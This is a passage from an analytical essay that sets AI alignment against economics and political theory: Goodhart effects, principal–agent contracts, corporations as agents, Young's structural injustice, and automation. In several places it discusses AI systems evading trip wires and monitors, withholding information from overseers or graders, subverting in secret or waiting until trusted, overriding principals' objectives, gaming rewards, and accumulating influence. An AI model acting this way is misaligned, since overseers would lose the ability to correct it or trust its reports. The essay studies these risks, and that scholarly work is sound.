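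*Concrete Problems* proposes several remedies that management researchers would recognize, such as capping the reward. Holmström and Milgrom give a deeper reason for weak rewards, but their reasoning does not automatically apply to machines. The teacher with a small bonus still teaches pupils to think because the teacher wants to. A cleaning robot has no motive besides its reward, so it may do less if the reward is weak. Language models are more like the teacher, since they acquire habits from ordinary text before developers start rewarding them. Developers often subtract a penalty when a model moves too far from those habits, and the penalty works much like (*t* − 3)² in the teacher's choice. However, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which the mathematical study *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites, found that such a penalty does not solve the problem when the reward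 occasionally contains enormous errors.

Another proposal is to combine several rewards. Amodei and colleagues warn that one trick might work against all of them. Ridgway had already found that people with several measures must guess how to trade one off against another, and that when the US Air Force combined its measures into a single score, morale fell and crews turned against each other. England's star ratings combined dozens of measures, yet researchers found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care. This evidence suggests that extra measures help only if they cover the work that people would otherwise neglect.

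Bevan and Hood favour audits, unpredictable checks and in-person inspections. *Concrete Problems* contains rough counterparts: hiding from a system how its reward works, and planting "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would leave alone. Both works acknowledge the main limit of such checks, which is that someone or something that knows about a check may evade it. Amodei and colleagues concede that a capable system might recognize a trip wire and avoid it. Bevan and Hood discuss Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A statistical monitor applied to the historical data would have identified him in 1988, but they think he would have kept his killings below its threshold if he had known it.

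In-person inspections work partly because people on site talk to the inspectors. Bevan and Hood report that nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia rarely leave without a useful tip from a staff member. AI developers could try to reproduce this by having one model report on another. But if both models have learned to score well with the same grader, the reporting model may withhold information whenever it predicts that the grader will reward silence.

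## Principal–agent theory, corporations and bureaucracies

The central question of principal–agent theory is how someone who needs help with a task (the *principal*) can get good work from a helper (the *agent*) who knows more and may prefer to do something else. Targets and inspections are partial answers. Safety researchers ask much the same question about AI systems and call it the alignment problem. They have borrowed openly from economists, and most of the argument has been about what the theory implies.

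### A contract with a hidden action

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) contains a small example that needs only arithmetic. To make it concrete, suppose a firm hires someone to run a sales campaign that will bring in nothing, $1,000 or $7,000. The second column shows the dollar value of the time and trouble the seller's effort takes.

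| Seller's choice | Cost of effort | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1,000 | Chance of $7,000 | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Moderate effort | $1,000 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | $4,000 |
| Hard work | $2,000 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | $6,000 |

The firm sees the sales but not the effort. If it paid a fixed wage, the seller would make no effort. Its best contract pays $3,000 if the campaign brings in $7,000, and nothing otherwise. Hard work then earns the seller $2,500 on average, which leaves $500 after the cost of the effort. A moderate effort also leaves $500 ($1,500 less $1,000). Economists usually assume that the agent breaks such a tie in the principal's favour, since a few extra cents would make hard work the better choice. The firm expects to keep $6,000 − $2,500 = $3,500.

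If the firm could watch the seller, it could pay $2,000 for hard work and keep $4,000. The seller's extra $500 is an *agency rent*, a surplus the agent gets because the principal can't see what the agent does. The firm could avoid paying it by selling the whole campaign to the seller for $4,000 in advance. The seller would keep all the revenue and so have good reason to work hard, but few sellers have the money or want the risk.

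Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard. Hidden information, or adverse selection, exists before anyone signs a contract. In George Akerlof's 1970 example, the owners of used cars know which ones are bad. If half the cars are worth $10,000 and half $4,000, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $7,000, so owners of good cars stop selling. Buyers can respond by *screening* (having a mechanic inspect the car), and honest owners by *signalling* (offering a warranty). *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) applies both ideas to a company choosing a language model.

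*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that conflicting interests alone are not enough to cause either problem. If the firm could watch the seller work, the seller would dislike hard work just as much, but the firm could pay for it.

### Contracts with gaps

AI developers face both problems. Nobody can follow everything an AI agent does during a long task, and good behaviour in tests may not reveal what a model will do after its release. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, complain that safety researchers have invented unnecessary new names for these problems. They take "covert subversion", in which a model secretly works against its overseers now, to be hidden action, and "deferred subversion", in which a model behaves well until people trust it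 with more power, to be hidden information.

The match is good for covert subversion but looser for deferred subversion, which involves both problems. The model hides its aims and behaves well until it has gained enough access to act on them. Rauba and colleagues concede that the distinction between the two problems is less clear for language models, because it is hard to say when a model enters into a contract. The economic names are still useful in practice, because they help a developer decide whether to test more before release or watch more closely afterwards. But Rauba and colleagues mostly leave the remedies they take from economics, such as reputations and tournaments, as questions for future research. A reputation only restrains an agent that wants something the principal can withhold, and it isn't obvious what that would be for a language model.

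Eight years earlier, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) had approached alignment through a different branch of the theory. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist and Gillian Hadfield a professor of law and economics, and they cite the older literature at length. Nobody can write a complete contract, which would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Even an order that looks complete, such as 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200, doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

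Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour, has gaps for reasons similar to those that leave gaps in contracts. Its designers can't think of everything, and thinking of more takes time and money. They also can't express some of what they want in a form that a learning algorithm can use, just as a contract can't usefully include terms that no court could check. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle among the targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such mistakes as routine and largely unavoidable.

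Human contracts work reasonably well because law and custom fill their gaps. A judge would not make anyone pay for rotten peas, and most traders would replace them without being asked. A reward function has no such law or custom behind it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI systems that could fill gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms around them. Their proposal goes well beyond renaming an old problem, but it has been slow to produce tools. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still called the proposal's implications for language models underexplored, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits the pair but describes their work as mostly a conceptual framework.

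Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also identify the main weakness of the comparison. The seller disliked hard work before meeting the firm, and a bonus doesn't change that. An AI developer chooses the system's goal and trains the system towards it, so in principle there is no conflict for a contract to resolve. They answer that a conflict appears as soon as the reward function differs from what people want. The system then pursues its reward even where this makes people worse off. A more powerful system might also withhold information to stop its designers from correcting the goal.

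### Do cleverer agents cost more?

The first half of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes AI getting ever better at producing what people can measure. In the second half, AI systems that seek influence become entrenched, and people eventually lose control of them for good. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this story does not fit the large literature on agency. Hanson thinks rents plausibly grow in proportion to the value of the work. If every sum in the sales example doubles, the seller's rent rises from $500 to $1,000, but the firm's profit also doubles, from $3,500 to $7,000. As Hanson read it, Christiano's story requires the agents' gains to grow so much faster than this that people end up catastrophically worse off, and Hanson knew of nothing in the literature that supported this.

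Agents in the standard principal–agent models are already perfectly rational, and their rents are still usually modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers and doubts that the child would be safer with less capable ones. Anyone who thinks AI is radically different should therefore have to argue for it. But Hanson also lists conditions that make agency problems harder, and two of them, hidden actions and easy coordination among agents, could well apply to thousands of copies of one AI model.

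Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the early model of AI races, answered Hanson with examples of real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator removed him. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study agents whom strong institutions will punish for betrayal, so Hanson's conclusion depends on institutions that can also restrain powerful AI. One reader objected that these anecdotes prove little unless child rulers lose their thrones more often than adults do. That comparison would be a fair test of Hanson's example, but nobody in the discussion made it.

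In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) asked Christiano whether his story required extremely high rents. He didn't think so, because AI agents could earn ordinary rents, accumulate them, and only later use their wealth to gain influence or fight. Agency theory can help estimate the rents but not what agents do with them. If a worker spends her earnings on a gun and shoots her employer, the harm to the employer is not an agency rent. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the theory does not contradict Christiano, though they found Hanson's reading of the original post reasonable.

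They thought new models could still help predict how large AI's rents might be. Complex tasks tend to raise rents, while competition among systems that are easy to copy should lower them. A commenter, Wei Dai, asked why competition would not eliminate rents, since rival agents could keep offering to work for less. The sales contract suggests that cheaper offers can't remove the rent unless the rivals can also afford to pay something in advance. If a rival offered to run the campaign for a $2,000 bonus, hard work would leave the rival with a loss, so the firm could expect only moderate effort and a profit of $3,000. The firm does better to pay the $3,000 bonus and keep $3,500.

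Carlier and Davidson found the theory much less useful for the older fear, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an AI system will do something disastrous that its owners never considered. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification. It finds a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. Most agency models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they exclude this kind of disaster. Despite extensive searching, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

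Economists do have a result about unknown actions. Dütting and colleagues describe a 2015 theorem by Gabriel Carroll, which shows that a principal who knows only some of the agent's options gets the best guarantee by paying a fixed share of the proceeds. Suppose the firm pays the seller half. Hard work then leaves the seller with $1,000, so the seller will switch to an unknown trick only if it pays at least as well. Such a trick must bring in at least $2,000 on average, of which the firm keeps at least $1,000. The $3,000 bonus protects the firm less. Under that contract, the seller would do as well as with hard work by using an effortless trick that has a one-in-six chance of producing $7,000 in sales and otherwise produces none, and the firm would expect only about $667.

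Carroll's guarantee would not help with Russell's machine. In Carroll's model, the worst possible outcome is a campaign that earns nothing, and the firm can measure the campaign's earnings. An agent that shares in gains but can't pay for losses has no financial reason to avoid an outcome far worse than zero.

In the comments on the review, Hanson objected that people can dismiss any theory by saying its assumptions are unproven, and argued that simple models of unforeseen actions might still be useful, as the supply and demand model is. Carlier and Davidson replied that the economists they had consulted expected to learn little from such models, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Another commenter, who otherwise praised the review, noted that much of it relies on the two having failed to find certain papers, but that they hadn't described how they searched.

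If their search was reasonably complete, Hanson's argument about the burden of proof is weak, because it requires a literature on agents far more capable than their principals, and hardly any exists. This doesn't make Christiano's story likely, since a theory that hasn't been applied to such agents can't support either side. There is some direct evidence that conflicts occur. A comment on Hanson's post describes a 2023 experiment by S. Phelps and R. Ranson in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. That is far from a catastrophe, but tests like this could replace some of the argument by analogy.

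### Markets and bureaucracies as social technologies

Principal–agent analyses of AI usually treat the system as something like an employee, while other writers compare it to the whole organization. Kuipers (2012) thought the risk of robots taking over the world was very small, but argued that people already share the planet with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations. If that is right, people who fear runaway AI are largely restating an old worry about institutions that nobody fully controls.

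Farrell and Shalizi (2026), a political scientist and a statistician, have since made a more careful version of the argument in *AI as Social Technology*. They begin with Herbert Simon, who studied both organizations and early AI. Simon held that people can't grasp the full complexity of the world, so they settle for solutions that are good enough and build institutions to share the work. Markets and bureaucracies let millions of strangers coordinate by reducing an enormous amount of detail to manageable simplifications, which Farrell and Shalizi call "coarse-grainings". Someone buying steel, for instance, can go by its price without knowing how it was made.

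Every simplification discards information, and somebody usually gains from what it leaves out. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect each load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix a poor batch with just enough good grain to lift it into a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the system looked purely technical.

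Farrell and Shalizi then argue that a large language model is another coarse-graining, of a vast body of text. Like markets and bureaucracies, they say, it is a *social technology*, a way of reorganizing relations among people. Like other statistical models, it trades accuracy in rare cases for accuracy in common ones, so a government that used it to summarize public comments might miss the one comment that reported a new problem. They want researchers to ask what each technology leaves out, who benefits, and what happens when these technologies are combined. For example, senior Chinese officials have judged provincial officials by economic statistics, which the provincial officials learned to manipulate. If senior officials turn to reports written by a language model, their subordinates will try to influence the documents the model reads.

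Farrell and Shalizi end their argument by addressing people who expect AI to replace bureaucracy with perfect obedience. Many official decisions involve goals with no common scale. In the 1930s, for example, the US Work Projects Administration had to choose between helping the unemployed immediately and spending to revive the economy. Someone has to decide how much each goal matters before an optimizer can weigh them, and that decision is political. They conclude that better control over subordinates would not remove the frustrations of bureaucracy, because these do not come only from bad solutions to the principal–agent problem.

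This is a good argument against the idea that AI can make government objective, but it is less reassuring about who will make the political choices. A cabinet could hand them to an AI system, which would choose even if there were no correct answer. People who fear a loss of human control worry about that, whether or not they believe the system would choose well.

### A complaint about theory

In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi write that current descriptions of AI "regularly steal metaphors and ideas" from older debates about bureaucracies, nations and markets. They don't name a safety researcher who used a source without citing it, although the sentence sounds like an accusation of missing credit. The older works they mention there include H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction and James C. Scott's defence of stateless ways of life.

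Farrell and Shalizi mainly object that the theory is wrong. They criticize the "rationalism" in AI debates for treating relations between people and AI as strategic competition among rational agents. Principal–agent theory starts from the same assumption, so on their view borrowing more of it would make things worse. They would rather researchers borrow from Simon, but that isn't enough either. A paper they criticize at length, by Justin Bullock and two co-authors, already builds explicitly on Simon. They think it draws the wrong conclusion from him by claiming that advanced AI could largely overcome the limits he described.

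Their own reference list also omits *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* and Carlier and Davidson's review, although it includes a 2025 report, co-written by Gillian Hadfield, on risks from many interacting AI systems. A reader who relied on the list would not learn that safety researchers had spent years debating what a social science could teach them.

In *How should social science think about AI?*, Farrell (2026) follows the sociologist Charles Tilly in tracing modern social science to the upheavals of the Industrial Revolution, when people needed reliable information about how others were living. Farrell argues that AI calls for similar work, but that the US government is cutting its support while AI companies offer social scientists large sums. Farrell also blames the social sciences themselves, which Tilly had complained were still preoccupied with nineteenth-century anxieties,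 and wants them to study large historical changes again. In a November interview with Sahay (2026), *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, Farrell argued that researchers at AI companies fixate on alignment and neglect mundane problems such as basic cybersecurity.

The weakest part of this position is its denial that AI systems are usefully seen as agents. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, called the view of these systems as agents "fundamentally misconceived", and Farrell and Shalizi build on their work. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 are a problem for this argument. A model that keeps or breaks a promise depending on what it expects its grader to reward behaves much like the agents in economic theory and unlike a library. It could also be a summary of human culture, so researchers don't have to choose one description for every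 purpose.

### Corporations made of people

Safety writers have a standard reply to the comparison between superintelligences and corporations. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky grants that corporations can plan strategically and try to deceive people, but argues that other people can usually understand what corporations are doing because they are made up of humans. Outsiders can also spot their mistakes, as when a company does something stupid and its share price falls. Yudkowsky expects that people won't be able to understand a superintelligence or spot its mistakes in the same way.

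Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence: systems that think faster than people, systems that combine many minds, and systems that think better than any person can. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* concludes that corporations come closest to the collective kind, though still well short of what Bostrom had in mind. A company can employ ten thousand people to process insurance claims, but ten thousand ordinary chess players voting on each move would probably still lose to the best computer. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* reports an early version of this argument from Luke Muehlhauser, who argued that organizations are less versatile than human beings.

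This argument works well against Kuipers, who called corporations intelligent agents. It mostly doesn't apply to Farrell and Shalizi, who deny that markets and bureaucracies have intentions and never call them brilliant. They think older institutions matter because people have two centuries of experience with vast systems that no one fully controls.

But that experience comes from institutions that needed people to run them. Farrell and Shalizi note that officials who know local conditions can improve on orders from the top. Staff can also refuse an order or tell a newspaper about it. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagines an economy run without people, where automated companies mine resources to conquer territory and mine more resources, forever. Alexander admitted that this was "obviously weird". But the more work companies and governments hand to machines, the less the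 history of human organizations helps predict how they will behave.

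## Structural injustice and structural risk

Institutions can also harm people even when everyone in them behaves normally and means no harm. The political theorist Iris Marion Young called one kind of this harm *structural injustice*. Her concept sounds a lot like structural risk, the danger that comes from the incentives and relations among many actors.

### Sandy's search for a home

Young's main example in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) and her book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) is Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys the run-down building where she lives to convert it into condominiums. Sandy already spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for somewhere closer to work. An agent goes out of his way to help, but the few apartments near the mall are too expensive, and the wait for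 a housing subsidy is about two years. She uses her savings as a down payment on a car so she can live farther out. After two months she finds a one-bedroom apartment a 45-minute drive from the mall. The landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there usually do. Sandy no longer has the money and may become homeless.

Nobody in the story has cheated Sandy, and she has done nothing wrong. Young also denies that she is merely unlucky, because a city that leaves housing to the market will predictably have too few decent cheap homes. For example, professionals who want to live near the centre give investors a reason to pay for conversions. They act within the law and for ordinary reasons, and many regret the result.

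Young formally defines structural injustice in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005). It exists when institutions together put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving other people power or abundant resources. Her example in the paper is the clothing industry. According to research she cites, the retailer J.C. Penney alone had over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries. The workers who sewed the clothes often received less than 6% of the retail price, and the small factories that employed them were often close to bankruptcy.

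People usually assign responsibility by finding out who caused a harm and blaming them, which generally clears everyone else. Young calls this the liability model and wants to keep it. A bank that refuses to lend in poor districts deserves blame, but punishing it would not create enough apartments. She therefore adds a second kind of responsibility, which everyone whose actions contribute to the injustice shares. It is a responsibility to change the future by acting together to reform the institutions. Even Sandy shares it, partly because she follows everyone else in preferring the suburbs, and that preference draws shops and good schools away from the city.

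This seems to make nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young's answer is a set of guides for deciding who should do what. In the 2011 book there are four:

1. *Power.* People should concentrate on the injustices they can influence most, and those with little power should put pressure on those with more.
2. *Privilege.* People who benefit from the structure have a special responsibility, because they can adapt to a change without serious hardship.
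3. *Interest.* The victims want change most and often understand the problem best, so they should have particular influence over the remedy.
4. *Collective ability.* People who already belong to an organized group, such as a union or a church, can act together more easily than strangers.

The 2003 lecture had the first three and, in place of the fourth, "connection", the link between a person's own actions and the injustice.

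### The argument for rediscovery

Someone who wanted to accuse writers on structural risk of repeating Young could argue as follows:

1. Both trace harm to ordinary actions that people take under pressure from their circumstances.
2. Both hold that such harm doesn't need a culprit.
3. Young published first.
4. Structural risk is therefore her idea under another name.

The first step is mostly right. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the level of risk would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently. Housing passes this test because, if Sandy's landlord had refused to sell, she would have kept her home but the city would still have had almost as many people in her position.

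The two cases differ, however, in who benefits. Both laboratories in the earlier prisoner's dilemma lose by racing, so both would welcome a binding agreement. In the housing case, people who own houses near the mall gain from high prices and may well vote against new apartments. A reformer can stop an arms race by appealing to everyone's self-interest, if someone can enforce the agreement, but that appeal won't get Sandy a home. Young needed a theory of responsibility because helping people like Sandy would require others to give something up.

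People in both fields disagree about the second step. In the comments on Krueger's post about structural risk, the safety researcher Rohin Shah took "structural" to suggest that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) limits its definition of structural risk to harms for which "no single agent is at fault". Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test does not require that no one be at fault. The Uber engineers who switched off the emergency brake may have been at fault even if other engineers under the same pressure would have done the same.

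Young's successors have a similar dispute. She treated homelessness as a structural injustice without a general culprit. The political theorist Maeve McKeown replied in 2021 that it is often *avoidable*, because powerful agents could change the structure but don't. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) explains that McKeown holds these agents morally responsible, along with those who deliberately keep an unjust structure going for their own gain. The second step is therefore true only in the weak sense that neither kind of harm requires a culprit, though either may have one.

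Young's lecture came almost sixteen years before Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, but she did not claim to have invented what the two concepts share. She took from the sociologist Anthony Giddens the idea that people maintain social structures by following their rules. She credits Jean-Paul Sartre with the term "counter-finality", which means a collective result that nobody intends and that may defeat everyone's aims. Robert Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma is much closer to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of nuclear deterrence than anything Young wrote.

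Young added a judgement about justice. In *AI and Structural Injustice*, a chapter of a 2022 handbook, Himmelreich and Lim divide her concept into an analytical part, made up of structural explanations that they describe as well known in the social sciences, and an evaluative part, which is a theory of justice. Structural risk overlaps with the analytical part but includes no theory of justice. A distinction by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff fits even better. In *Structural Harm, Structural Injustice, Structural Repair*, he separates structural injustice from structural harm, which is only an unfortunate result of how a society works. Structural risk is the chance of structural harm, which may or may not be unjust, so the fourth step of the argument fails.

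### One without the other

In the earlier example of AI that makes submarines easier to track, the two rival countries could be equally powerful and have fair societies. The pressure to strike first would still be a structural risk, but no group would be dominating another, and a war would kill the leaders along with everyone else.

Suppose that most large employers in a city buy the same screening software, which ranks applicants lower if they have gaps in their employment. Each employer has a sensible reason to use it. People who left work to look after a sick parent can't get interviews, while other applicants get jobs more easily. This is structural injustice as Young defines it. An estimate of the chance of future catastrophes would leave this harm out, because it has already happened and won't end civilization.

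The two concepts can also rank the same choices differently. Suppose a city of a million people has two ways to put an AI system in charge of housing. The first carries a 1% chance of a collapse that makes everyone homeless. The second is certain to make the 10,000 poorest tenants homeless, but lowers the cost of housing for everyone else. The expected number of homeless people is 10,000 in both cases. Young would condemn the second plan, but her concept gives her little basis for objecting to the first, which threatens rich and poor alike. A safety researcher would probably fear the first more, since after a total collapse nobody would be left to help the homeless.

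But a single case often involves both. In *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019) imagine an AI platform that forecasts harvests. It predicts that in five years maize yields will fall by 20% in a region that grows a tenth of the world's crop. The loss would be only 2% of world production, but growers might hoard maize on seeing the forecast, and exporting countries might ban exports, as some did in 2008. Prices would then rise, and this would most hurt the roughly 820 million people who already lacked secure food. The forecast would be accurate and the growers' caution understandable. This is a risk because it may not happen, but it would also be a structural injustice in Young's sense if richer buyers and traders profited while the poorest went hungry.

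### What writers on structural risk read

Schim van der Loeff and colleagues call for a "structural approach" to harms for which no individual can be held accountable, which is very nearly Young's subject. They credit the approach to Zwetsloot and Dafoe. The rest of their 36 references cover AI ethics, AI governance, climate and food, and do not include Young.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article names no theorist of structure and has no reference list. Its examples come largely from the study of war and deterrence, but it also mentions that segregation can arise without anyone wanting it. Young's work on housing would have been a good source to cite for that point.

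*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) cites more than a hundred works and draws mainly on complexity science, security studies and futures studies. Kilian sorts structural risks into three groups. In the first, a social structure leads to a dangerous use of AI, as when programmers' custom of publishing their work leads a company to release a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. In the second, an AI system changes society, as social media algorithms may have done by steering users towards more extreme material. The third consists of feedback loops between the two. Kilian's definition of structural risk includes "power asymmetries", and the paper cites Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, a book about how automated systems treat poor people, but it does not cite Young. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) also uses complexity science, to explain how a society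 could come to depend too heavily on AI. Kilian thanks Pilditch for comments, so it is not surprising that the two papers draw on the same field.

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly destroys or cripples humanity, with an *accumulative* one, in which smaller harms build up until society can't recover from the next shock. In the paper's scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Surveillance and faked videos have destroyed trust. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, so regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

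Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that none was as tightly connected as today's. That connectedness is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not to expect it to be permanent. COVID-19, which Kasirzadeh uses as an example, reached almost every country within months, but economies recovered.

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis to trace how one failure leads to another, and credits its pioneers, including Ludwig von Bertalanffy, Jay Forrester and Donella Meadows. The paper cites neither Young nor Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Kasirzadeh already knew Young's concept of structural injustice and had defended its relevance to algorithmic fairness in a 2022 paper, but evidently did not think an argument about existential risk needed it.

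Kasirzadeh's argument might still have gained from Young's work. In the 2040 scenario, mass unemployment and extreme wealth matter because they leave society less able to survive a shock. Young would call them unjust even if no shock ever came. The two views could also favour different policies, since putting down riots efficiently might make society more resilient without making it fairer.

Kasirzadeh's failure to cite *Governing Boring Apocalypses* is harder to defend. That 2018 paper, which applied disaster research to existential risk, is closer to the accumulative hypothesis than anything by Young, and Kasirzadeh thanks Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote it, for feedback.

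### Where Young is the starting point

Research on AI does use Young, but mostly in work on fairness and ethics. Himmelreich and Lim begin with a case of racial bias and argue that her concept of structural injustice can help people notice, and perhaps anticipate, such biases. *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* applies her model of shared responsibility to biased AI systems and recommends different actions to people in different social positions. Buddeberg, in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, extends that responsibility to examining the norms by which people judge AI. Browne's book *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* is about structural injustice in AI and reproductive technology.

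*The Benchmark Trap* applies her ideas to the evaluation of AI models and argues that the injustices it finds there are avoidable in McKeown's sense. It is one of the few applications of Young's theory to a practice that safety researchers also depend on, since they use benchmarks to measure what models can do.

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson made a related complaint. They noted that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. They thought the dominant technical agenda could not answer critical questions, and that only an approach that included society as well as technology could limit AI's present and future dangers. They objected to the choice of research questions, which citing Young would not change. Kilian, for example,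 cites their article to support studying AI as part of a complex system, but gives less attention to whose terms should count.

### An AI race by Young's four guides

Leaving Young out matters more if her work would lead to different advice. A writer on structural risk would recommend changing the incentives that create the prisoner's dilemma between the two laboratories. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say this takes a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, a way to monitor them and the political means to punish anyone who breaks them. They say much less about who has to do this. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues suggest that democratic governments are probably best placed to lead.

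Young's first guide, power, also points to governments, the heads of the laboratories and the companies that supply their chips. Google DeepMind's paper concentrates on misuse and on AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' wishes. It largely sets structural risks aside because they often require new norms or institutions, which are much harder for a developer to bring about. That is a reasonable limit for a technical plan, and the paper adds that much of the technical work will help with structural risks too. But by Young's standard, a company that can't solve a problem alone still has to use the influence it has. It could support a law that slows its rivals as much as itself, which would put it at far less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone. If it had the power to change the rules and refused, McKeown would hold it morally responsible for the result.

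The second guide, privilege, covers people whom race models usually leave out because only the developers are players. Investors, well-paid engineers and businesses that profit from better AI may have no say over the pace of development, but Young would still ask more of them than of other people because they could accept slower progress without serious hardship. This guide probably adds the most to writing on structural risk, where authors usually discuss how to change the incentives of people who benefit from a race.

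Interest is less useful if the race might kill everyone, because everybody would then have much the same interest in stopping it and nobody would have lived through the harm. It helps more with setting the terms of an agreement. The best joint outcome in the game is for both laboratories to be careful, but their customers might still pay too much, and workers replaced by their products might get nothing. Young would want these customers and workers to influence the agreement from the beginning.

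The fourth guide, collective ability, suggests a remedy that does not appear in the two-laboratory game. An engineer who refuses to rush will probably be replaced. But if the staff of both laboratories promised to withhold work worth $3 billion from whichever one rushed, the effect would be the same as that of the $3 billion fine in the earlier example. The staff would face a collective action problem of their own, because a laboratory could offer large bonuses to anyone who kept working. Mancur Olson would expect many to accept. Young's preference for groups that already exist makes sense here, since a union or professional association has already solved part of this problem.

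The staff cannot learn from any of the guides how likely rushing is to cause a disaster, which determines whether the laboratories need a penalty or only reassurance about each other. Young's model also relies on people having time to persuade one another, organize, and change course when a reform has unexpected results. Housing reformers have had decades to do this, but people who expect human-level AI within two years may have time for only one attempt.

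## Gradual disempowerment and the political economy of automation

A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that if businesses and governments no longer needed anybody's work, humanity could permanently lose control of its future through ordinary competition, without an AI system ever seizing power. People have feared for two centuries that machines would make them powerless, but the paper doesn't cite the best-known writers on the subject.

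### Two centuries of argument about machines

The economist David Ricardo at first believed that machinery benefited every class. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* saying he had been wrong. He imagined a capitalist who pays workers £13,000 a year to produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. The capitalist keeps £2,000 as profit and has £13,000 for the next year's wages. One year he has half the workers build a machine, so he ends up with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of necessities. He takes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for wages. He is as rich as before but can employ fewer than half as many people.

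In a letter that summer, Ricardo wrote that if machines could do all the work, only people who owned capital would be able to consume anything. He still opposed discouraging machinery, because he expected that doing so would drive capital abroad.

Karl Marx's "Fragment on Machines", from his notebooks of 1857–58, describes production as one automatic system, with workers standing beside it as supervisors. Marx expected this to undermine capitalism, which measures wealth by labour time while constantly reducing the labour it needs. He hoped people would eventually have far more free time.

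In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi argued that the nineteenth-century market treated labour as a commodity like any other, and that society kept protecting itself with factory laws, trade unions and other limits on the market. He called the spread of markets and the reaction against it a "double movement".

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), warned in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of slave labour, and that anyone who competes with it must accept a slave's conditions. He also thought that an organization that used people as cogs was already a kind of machine.

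The political theorist Langdon Winner traced the fear of runaway technology through modern political thought in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). One of his explanations for this fear was "reverse adaptation", in which people change their goals to suit the tools they have. A school does this if it drops essays because its computers can only mark multiple-choice tests.

### Old tasks and new ones

Ricardo's example leaves out the new jobs that often follow new machines. In the 2010s, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a model that includes them. In it, firms assign each production task to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation displaces labour by moving tasks from workers to machines, but demand for labour rises again when new tasks appear in which people have the advantage, as they once did in programming.

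Suppose a country spends its income equally on 100 tasks, and people do 60 of them. Workers then receive 60% of all income, a fraction economists call the *labour share*.

| | Tasks people do | Tasks machines do | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
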